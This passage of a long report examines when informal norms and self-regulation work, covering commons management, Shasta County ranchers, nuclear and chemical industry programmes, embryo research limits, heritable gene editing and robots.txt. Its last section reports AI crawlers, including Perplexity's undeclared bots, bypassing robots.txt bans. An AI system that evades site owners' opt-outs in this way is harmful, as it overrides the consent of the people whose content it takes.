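| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear physical boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suited to local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
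| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties rise with the seriousness or context of the breach | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government accepts users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups organised within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Each condition was associated with more frequent success, although the result for the last one was only marginally significant. The association was strongest for monitors who were users themselves or answered to users. In Nepal's Jylachitti forest, for example, households paid two guards and supervised their work. In another Nepali forest, Dhulkhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to cut too much timber. Monitoring can also take almost no extra work. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation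 system water one section of land at a time, so neighbours can see anyone who takes water out of turn.

These figures do not give the odds that a new group will succeed, because researchers chose which communities to write about, and the same author often judged both whether a condition was present and whether the community had succeeded. Success or failure can also affect whether a condition is present. A study of 95 forest communities in India found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hire guards after problems arise. In *Design principles in commons science*, Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold (2016) later defended their analysis against Araral, a critic whose account they thought contained factual errors.

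Other critics consider the principles too rigid. Herders in the Sahel successfully share overlapping grazing areas without sharp boundaries by negotiating access case by case. In Zimbabwe's Nkayi District, people preferred to spend their time reaching consensus rather than imposing penalties, and the village that managed its water best also had the liveliest social life. A more worrying criticism is that users may formally have a say while powerful locals or officials make the decisions.

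### Cattle in Shasta County

The law professor Robert Ellickson studied whether neighbours settle disputes according to the law. Shasta County in northern California suited the question because its law on damage by cattle varied by area. Cattle owners were not liable for accidental damage their animals did on unfenced property in "open range", which covered most of the county's rural land, but they were liable where the county had "closed" the range.

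Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied how neighbors in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over trespassing cattle. He conducted 73 interviews, 28 with local landowners and most of the rest with judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and officials, and checked court files and aerial photographs. The legal status of the land made no difference to how people settled these disputes. Nearly everyone thought owners should keep their cattle off other people's land, whatever the law said, and that the victim of an occasional intrusion should put up with minor damage. In most years nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

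Residents instead kept a rough mental account of what they owed each other. They also dealt with one another over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, so a farmer whose hay had been eaten could collect the debt in some other way. If a rancher let the debt grow, neighbours gossiped first. They might then threaten to harm the animals or drive them somewhere inconvenient, then complain to county officials. Claims for money came later, and lawsuits last. Because one stray cow did not end cooperation, this resembles the forgiving strategies of game theory more than the grim strategy.

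The system worked badly on people with fewer ties to the area. One rancher, who had lived there for about ten years, let his herd roam and ignored the gossip. His neighbours complained to the county cattlemen's association, thinking he would care about his reputation among other large ranchers, but he ignored that too. The association's president explained that the rancher hadn't been in the county very long. Victims had used lawyers in only two disputes in the area Ellickson studied, and other residents regarded all four people in those disputes as outsiders or oddballs.

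In the 1991 book that grew out of this work, Ellickson called a group close-knit if power is broadly distributed within it and the information needed for informal control circulates easily. The condition about power is harder to support with the Shasta County evidence. Others who have re-examined that evidence emphasise that ranchers and farmers did not depend on each other equally.

Order in the county sometimes depended on threats and on government. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal, which is a crime in California. The area's elected supervisor told the rancher with the roaming herd that he would support closing the range unless the rancher built three miles of fence. Existing law had little visible influence on these disputes, but officials found that threatening a new law could get a rancher's attention.

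The stakes were usually small, too. Feeding a stray animal for months cost perhaps $10 to $100, and people who suffered unusually large losses were more likely to ask for money. Ellickson's interviews were not a random sample, but they show that neighbours can do without the law when they have little to gain by breaking a norm. They are weaker evidence about cases where breaking one would be very profitable.

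### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit and grade each site. At an annual closed session, chief executives see all the operators ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Executives near the bottom have their low ranking shown to the people whose opinion probably matters most to them.

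Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers INPO a surprising success. His title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry. The Price-Anderson Act also ties operators together financially by requiring all of them to contribute if the damage from one nuclear accident exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance. The commentator Jack Devanney argues that this arrangement led the industry to create INPO, and that a plant outside INPO would find insurance almost impossible to get. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates, numerical grades and pressure from the rest of the industry among the means of holding plants accountable.

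Membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is legally voluntary, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They add that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. A careful operator was therefore less likely to lose business to a careless one.

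Nobody can say how much of the improvement in safety INPO caused. Every US operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened supervision after the same accident. INPO's grades are also confidential, which encourages frankness but means outsiders have to trust the industry's account. The arrangement has at least lasted. The NRC prepared its nuclear safety report, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), together with INPO.

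### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

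The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. A company could satisfy part of the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress, and one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

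King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using a federal database in which manufacturers report their toxic chemical releases, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size, in a given part of the industry, would normally produce, and measured how far each plant's releases were above or below that amount.

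Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or plants. This second test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly.

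The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among companies outside Responsible Care. The program may have shifted public pressure onto those companies, partly protecting its members from scrutiny.

Companies choose whether to join self-regulation programs, which complicates any comparison of members with nonmembers. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this by predicting a plant's membership from factors that should not affect its own emissions, including the situation of the firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole firm, but its Louisiana plant does not become cleaner as a direct result. The method fails if plants in the same firm share cleaner technology.

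Their sample covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample, and only some of its models showed increases, which were 7 to 9 per cent for air pollution relative to plant size. None of this work found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

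A fisherman who breaks a catch limit damages the stock he lives on, but a chemical company that pollutes mainly harms other people and suffers only if the industry's reputation does. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect that reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

### Outside certification

King and Lenox thought that independent checks might fix the programme, and the industry was already moving towards them. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered their findings by citing a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member.

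Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions from plants in a voluntary program. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other chemical plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

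These results count against the idea that a programme needs only an outside auditor, though they do not prove that certification had no effect. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a draft of the emissions study, the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals. They did not hold the company to any level of pollution, so one with modest goals and good paperwork could pass.

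Government rules also grew to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent in 2002, which left less for a voluntary scheme to add. Certification has a better record elsewhere. Two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management on which the chemical industry modelled its certificates, found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others did, but another found no link between certification and lower emissions.

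### Regulators in the background

INPO may have succeeded partly because the NRC stood behind it, and close government inspection also went with better-kept commitments in other industries. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Companies were more likely to carry out their commitments to regulate themselves when inspectors were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of punishment.

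One possible reason is that a company under threat promises whatever will make the threat go away. Companies with poor records of obeying the law were also significantly less likely to keep their promises. This limits what self-regulation can do, since those companies most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

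Andrew King takes a compatible view in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

### When a small fine makes things worse

A penalty does not always strengthen a norm. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Lateness at the six centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after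 twelve weeks, but lateness did not fall.

The best-known explanation is that the fine turned an imposition on the teacher into a service with a price. Parents who had felt guilty about being late now felt they were paying for the extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents may have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would follow. Until then, nobody had told them what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. Either explanation could explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since removing it does not restore the guilt or the fear.

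The details of the fine probably mattered. The teaching site Living Economics points out that the centres added it to the monthly bill, that few people knew who had been late, and that the amount never rose however often a parent was late. By contrast, in the communities with rising penalties in the review of Ostrom's principles, offenders learned from a mild first penalty that others had noticed and that the next one would be heavier.

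The famous day-care finding has a narrow base. The original data were weekly averages for each centre, which cannot show whether many parents were late occasionally or a few were late all the time. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, used the same design again to collect more detailed data. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, re-examined the result with online survey experiments. Surveys let researchers vary the conditions, but they measure what people say they would do rather than how parents actually behave.

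The study also tested only one size of fine, so it is not evidence that fines in general fail. Imas (2021), in *A fine is a price (by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini)*, connects it to the same researchers' "Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All". In one experiment there, students did worse on a test when offered a tiny payment for each correct answer than when offered none, but did better when offered more. In both studies, incentives backfired when they were large enough to change how people saw the situation but too small to produce the intended behavior.

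Guilt may matter less to companies than to parents, but the information effect could matter more. A company that does not know how a government would respond to a broken promise may be cautious. Once a statute sets the penalty at a small fixed sum, the company's lawyers can compare that sum with the profit from breaking the promise. In the earlier calculation, a small fine was enough to rescue a failing restraint, but this assumed that the fine added to the existing reasons for compliance. If the fine replaces some of those reasons, it has to be larger to make up for them. Penalties that rise with each breach, become public, or can end in the loss of a licence are harder to treat as a price.

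### Conditions and warning signs

The evidence is strongest for clear membership and accountable monitoring, and weakest for equal power. No study tested all of these conditions together, and the evidence on shared losses comes mainly from one industry.

| Condition | Evidence | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Few, stable and clearly identified members | Cox and colleagues: 31 of 39 communities with clear membership succeeded, against 2 of 24 without. INPO had few members. | Newcomers who never accepted the rule are active in the field. |
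| Visible conduct and accountable monitors | Cox and colleagues: 27 of 28 succeeded where monitors answered to users, against 2 of 10 elsewhere. Certifying management systems had no discernible effect on chemical emissions. | Members grade themselves, or auditors check procedures but not results. |
| Repeated dealings on many matters | Ellickson: gossip and mutual debts controlled most ranchers, but not one with weak ties to the area. | A member stops caring what the others think, or expects not to need them again. |
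| Penalties that rise | Cox and colleagues: 13 of 20 succeeded with them, 4 of 16 without. A flat fine increased lateness in the study by Gneezy and Rustichini. | Members commit the same breach repeatedly at the same cost, or the group never expels anyone. |
| Shared losses from a breach | Rees on nuclear operators. Chemical companies shared mainly a reputation. | One member can keep the profit while others bear the harm. |
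| Roughly equal power | Part of Ellickson's definition of a close-knit group, with little direct testing. | The largest members ignore complaints or rewrite the rules alone. |
| A regulator in the background | Short and Toffel: close inspection went with kept promises. The NRC could shut plants down. | Inspections become rare, or the threat of legislation fades. |

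## 1984–2026: limits on embryo research and gene editing, in law and in guidelines

Norms and statutes usually cover different conduct, which makes it hard to tell how much difference legal force makes. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in a laboratory is a rare exception, because it has been part of a criminal statute in the United Kingdom since 1990 but has only ever been a professional guideline in the United States.

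### Why day 14

In 1978 doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In 1979 the United States became the first country to propose a 14-day limit on embryo research, according to The Hastings Center's *Human Embryo Research Beyond 14 Days* (2021). The proposal came from a federal ethics board whose charter ran out before it had approved any project. Federal rules still required the board's approval, which blocked government funding until 1993. According to Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, which argues against such research, Congress has since 1996 renewed a ban on federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos.

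The British government gave the question to a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose 1984 report also settled on 14 days. At about that point a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the future axis of the body. Before then the embryo has no trace of a nervous system. It can also still split into identical twins, so some people found it hard to regard it as one individual. Biology did not dictate the exact day, and Warnock wanted a limit that nobody could misunderstand. She explained that "everyone can count up to 14", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

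The limit took six years to become law. In 1985 a bill to ban all embryo research won its first big vote in the House of Commons by a wide margin, then ran out of time. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority to apply Warnock's limits in the meantime. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set the limit at 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. It also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license and inspect each project. A researcher who keeps an embryo past the limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

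American researchers who use private or state money face no such law. They follow guidelines from the national academies and the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which university review committees and private funders use to decide what to allow. Federal grants had given the government influence over recombinant DNA work, and Congress gave up that kind of influence over embryo research by refusing to fund it.

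### When the limit began to bind

For decades the 14-day limit did not restrict scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish that long. Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body* notes that the rule did not bar any projects before 2016. In the terms of the repeated game, scientists had no temptation to defect, so decades of perfect compliance were almost no evidence of how strong the norm was.

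In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days before ending their experiments. No law required the New York team to stop. In a commentary published alongside the results, three supporters of the research, Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston, wrote that the 14-day rule had been effective "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it" (quoted by The Verge Today). They urged scientists and policymakers to consider revisiting it. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who led the Cambridge work, thought a longer limit would be useful but opposed any change without a consensus among the public, ethicists and scientists, according to BioEdge.

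The guideline and the statute had so far produced the same conduct, but they differed in who could change them. In May 2021 the ISSCR removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities and set no new maximum. It suggested that reviewers consider such projects case by case, in several stages, and decide when each experiment must stop.

The society had not consulted the public. Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the committee that wrote the guidelines, told Scientific American that an international consultation would have been too big for the society to run. Yet the new guidelines called on academies, funders and regulators to lead public conversations about research past 14 days. Sheetal Soni and Françoise Baylis pointed out this irony in an essay for The Hastings Center, and noted that the task force included some of the researchers behind the 2016 results. Those researchers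 stood to gain from looser rules, as did people who helped write the rules at Asilomar.

Nobody had breached the guideline, and the society rewrote it openly. New safety evidence had driven the change to the recombinant DNA rules, but it did not drive this one. Evidence can help settle whether so early an embryo could feel anything, but not how much respect people owe it. The main change by 2021 was that exceeding the limit had become feasible and scientifically valuable.

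In Britain, only Parliament could relax the 14-day limit. The HFEA's scientific advisers saw a case for extending it, because many miscarriages happen and some congenital conditions begin in the period after day 14. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) records that members agreed by a clear majority to recommend a fixed maximum of 28 days. After day 28, researchers can study tissue from miscarriages and terminations instead. Each project would have to justify going past day 14 and ask for the shortest time it needed. Parliament would also have to remove or change the law's reference to the primitive streak, as the HFEA's chief executive confirmed in BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024).

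Two years later the statute has not changed. The government left fertility law reform out of its legislative programme in May 2026, which the HFEA's chair called disappointing, according to HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026). In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested a limited reform that would let ministers extend the 14-day limit through secondary legislation. Parliament had allowed mitochondrial donation, an IVF technique that uses a second woman's egg to prevent inherited disease, by a similar route in 2015. The minister replied that the session was too full for immediate reform of the Act, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The regulator's briefing for the debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026), concentrated on patient safety, online clinics and fines, and its three areas for reform did not include the 14-day limit.

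### A public decision, or lost research

Supporters of the statute can point out that it forced scientists to make their case to the public. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, began a review of the limit and held a citizens' summit with more than 100 people broadly representative of the population. It also arranged conversations with about 200 others, many from groups that medical research tends to miss, according to its *Reviewing the 14-day rule*. Participants did not vote, because the council wanted to learn what people valued and why. The ISSCR had done nothing comparable before changing its guideline.

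Public discussion has not yet led to a public decision. Ministers have said that they lack parliamentary time, so the 14-day limit survives by default, though they have not defended it as the right one. In an earlier British exercise, many participants supported some extension, according to BioNews' *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research*. If a majority would now accept a longer limit, the statute is delaying what the public wants as well as what scientists want.

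The harm done by that delay is hard to estimate. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, when they could keep them alive for longer. The IVF specialist Simon Fishel has predicted enormous medical benefits from a 28-day limit. But Kirstin Matthews, a policy scholar at Rice University, told Scientific American that scientists still had plenty to learn from embryos younger than two weeks. Nobody can yet name a treatment that the limit has prevented, which is to be expected when the relevant experiments are illegal.

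Embryo models, structures grown from stem cells that imitate an early embryo, provide stronger evidence that statutes can obstruct research. In Australia, a legal interpretation that treats them as embryos has effectively halted work on them, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. In Britain, the existing rules do not cover them, and scientists have relied on a voluntary code since 2024. Both countries' laws predate the technology, and Australia's now covers too much while Britain's arguably covers too little.

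Legislatures can change these limits. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. The law had previously limited them to embryos left over from IVF. The bill kept the bans on reproductive cloning and on genetic changes that descendants could inherit, according to Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d'embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026). On balance, the British statute has done better than the guideline at stopping scientists from rewriting a moral limit themselves, though that advantage shrinks each year that Parliament does not consider the question.

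### He Jiankui and heritable editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so a resulting child can pass the change on. It became a practical prospect after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use.

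The statement did not name anyone to judge when those conditions were met. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also left room for future use in July 2018, when it suggested that editing embryos should be permissible in some circumstances, though it did not recommend an immediate change to the British ban (Williams, *Bioethics Council*).

Four months later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He Jiankui had kept the work secret, although a few American scientists knew about it and did not make it public. Chinese ministry rules from 2003 already forbade such experiments but carried no criminal penalty. A court instead convicted him of illegal medical practice in 2019 and sentenced him to three years in prison.

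After the breach, China turned the prohibition into criminal law, too late to protect the twins. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison for up to three years in serious cases and seven in the most serious. The country's civil code, which took effect the same year, also requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest.

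The 2015 consensus was meant to prevent any birth from an edited embryo until its conditions were met, and the twins may pass their edited genes to their children. Even a small chance of defection therefore matters a great deal. If 1,000 laboratories could perform the procedure and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting it in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 63 per cent.

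One person's breach caused the harm that the norm was meant to prevent, but it did not persuade other scientists that the rule had lapsed. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, which gave others reason to expect the same treatment if they repeated it. In 2023 the organisers of a later summit in London again found that nobody had established the procedure's safety, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

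### The American spending clause

The United States has no permanent statute against heritable editing, but since late 2015 Congress has added a clause of about 100 words to each year's spending legislation. Normally, an application to test a new treatment on people takes effect after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. The clause bars the agency from spending money even to acknowledge an application that involves an edited embryo, and treats the application as never received, so a trial cannot lawfully begin. Unlike the ban on federal research funding, this restriction also applies to companies that use only their own money.

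The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives left it out of a draft bill, but the full committee put it back. The clause also blocks mitochondrial donation. In 2021 the bioethicist Josephine Johnston told Scientific American that she would be "very surprised" if the clause stayed, but Congress kept renewing it. Attaching a restriction to a budget that must pass anyway saves its supporters from a separate vote, but the restriction lapses if opponents keep it out of the budget even once. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the clause had given people time to discuss the issue, but that scientists seemed less and less interested in discussing it.

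American law also does not cover every procedure that US physicians perform abroad. In 2016 the US physician John Zhang announced a birth after mitochondrial donation carried out in Mexico, and some researchers worried at the time that the country had been chosen for its lax rules.

### Start-ups and calls for a moratorium

In 2025 reporters found that three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, hoped to edit embryos. The first two have since closed. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that Bootstrap Bio ceased operations in late 2025, and attributes both closures to money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, said it shut down in March 2026 because of a dispute between its founders. Tie has since started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and obey US rules. Neither of the closed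 companies blamed the law or scientists' disapproval, so their failure is poor evidence that these restraints work.

Preventive has more substantial backing, including from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic conditions, and it has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, said at a 2025 meeting in California that someone with good funding could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

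The medical market for embryo editing is small because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can already screen their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that editing could help in fewer than a dozen US births a year, those to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Berry concluded that the technology's real use was enhancement, such as taller or more intelligent children. Experts doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing. But a company can sell editing to customers who merely believe it might work, so the temptation to sell it could grow well before the science is ready.

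Safety remains a serious obstacle to heritable editing. An edit may change some of an embryo's cells and not others, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells to check. But newer tools make fewer mistakes, and Lovell-Badge, who helped to organise the international summits, thinks the technology is "definitely getting there". If he is right, the norm against heritable editing is losing some of the protection that technical difficulty gave it, as the 14-day limit did in 2016.

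In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They repeated the call that November, after news of the start-ups, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*. Their reasons included unproven safety, the lack of medical need and the danger of a new eugenics. Smith and Hunt (2026) made the same case the following August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

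The organisations also fear that a scandal would damage trust in ordinary gene therapy, which treats patients without affecting their descendants. Their members therefore share an interest in restraint, much as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island, but the sanctions the organisations propose are weaker than the operators' were. They ask regulators, funders, journals and scientific societies to deny recognition to anyone who goes ahead outside established rules. This could ruin an academic career, but a company with private investors and a clinic abroad may not need grants or journal articles.

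Patent licences may constrain such a company more directly. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses two of the more precise editing tools, and told Undark that its written CRISPR licences prohibit any use for heritable changes in people. Preventive's team includes a co-inventor of one of those tools.

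## 1994–2026: robots.txt, Do Not Track and its legally backed successor

Researchers can rarely count breaches of a norm, because the people who commit them keep quiet. The web is an exception, since servers log every request they receive. The evidence is especially good for two kinds of opt-out. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay out, and people use a browser signal to ask websites not to track them. Sites were free to ignore the first such signal, Do Not Track, but California law requires businesses to honour its successor, Global Privacy Control.

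### The bargain behind robots.txt

Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that website owners use a text file at a fixed address, now known as robots.txt, to list the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid. The rules can apply to all crawlers or only to named ones, so an owner can let Google's crawler read everything but ask OpenAI's to stay out. The file cannot block a crawler that ignores it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version of the protocol in 2022, but compliance is still voluntary.

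Search engines had good reasons to comply with robots.txt. They needed pages to index, and site owners wanted the visitors that search results sent them. The pages owners wanted to keep out were often of little use to searchers. Owners could also see a crawler's visits in their server logs and block it if it misbehaved. Norms tend to hold under these conditions, when there is little temptation to cheat, breaches are visible, and the two sides deal with each other every day. The file became almost universal. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, found one on 582,281 of the 610,681 working sites they reached from a 2024 list of the most popular domains.

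AI companies use crawlers to collect training text, build search indexes, and fetch pages live when somebody asks a chatbot a question. A training crawler sends no visitors back, and a live fetch sends very few. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) estimates that AI applications fetched 135 pages for every visitor they sent to a publisher. Publishers were also getting fewer readers in return for letting Google crawl their sites. A hundred visits by its crawler brought them 454 readers in the second quarter of 2024 but only 312 a year later, after Google had expanded the AI summaries in its search results. Even on sites with AI licensing deals, the share of AI users who clicked through fell from 8.8 per cent to 1.33 per cent during 2025, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

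Website owners responded by adding bans on AI crawlers. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in major training collections under such restrictions rose from almost nothing to more than 5 per cent, and to more than a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a paper on paying for automated access to websites.

Site owners who have not blocked AI crawlers have not necessarily consented to them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) reports a survey of 203 professional artists, of whom 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt and 75 per cent would keep AI crawlers out if given the choice. Squarespace lets its users block AI crawlers with a single button, yet only 17 per cent of 293 artists with Squarespace sites had used it. Blocking crawlers can also hurt a site. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news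 publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

### How often crawlers comply

Compliance varies widely between crawlers. Liu and colleagues set up two websites whose robots.txt files banned AI crawlers and logged visits for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited. Seven complied, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ByteDance's crawler read the file and copied pages anyway. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file.

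Liu and colleagues also asked chatbots to open the banned pages. The tools built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read the file and stopped, but 20 of 23 crawlers that outside developers had connected to ChatGPT never looked at it. Cui and colleagues, however, found that ChatGPT-User opened forbidden pages on their server, even though OpenAI had promised in its documentation that the crawler would comply. The two teams ran different tests, and OpenAI may have changed the software between them.

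Researchers at Duke University (2025) used 40 days of logs from the university's websites to study a larger group of 130 bots that declared their names. They varied the instructions in robots.txt from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site. The stricter the instruction, the less the bots complied. The repeated game predicts this, since a crawler loses little by slowing down but gets nothing if it obeys a full ban. However, the logs came from a single institution, and bots that hide their identity may behave worse than those that declare it.

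TollBit reported that 3.3 per cent of AI requests bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26 per cent did in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that TollBit's figure had reached 30 per cent by the last quarter of 2025, and 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User. TollBit sells publishers a service that charges bots for access, so it benefits if publishers are worried.

Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show that crawlers became nine times less compliant, because the bypass rate also rises when site owners ban more pages. A bot that never reads robots.txt has a bypass rate of 3 per cent if bans cover 3 per cent of the pages it visits, and 30 per cent if owners extend the bans to 30 per cent of those pages. Owners were adding bans throughout this period. The mix of traffic also changed between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, as live fetching rose by about a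 third and training crawls fell by about 15 per cent. The academic tests suggest that live fetchers comply less often than training crawlers, so this shift alone would have raised the average bypass rate.

TollBit's next widely reported figure was lower. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of the page-fetching agents TollBit identified reached forbidden pages on European sites. This does not show that breaches halved, because the figure is a share of agents rather than requests and leaves out training and search crawlers.

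None of these counts fully captures bots that pretend to be something else. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which filters traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, documented the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler. According to *terms.txt*, Perplexity used undeclared names and changing network addresses to do this.

### Rewriting the promise

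On 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed the commitment to obey robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at users' request. OpenAI now says the file's rules may not apply, because a user has asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its own user-triggered fetcher. In March 2026 Google added a new agent to its list of fetchers that generally ignore robots.txt for this reason. Anthropic says all three of its bots, including the user-triggered one, obey the file.

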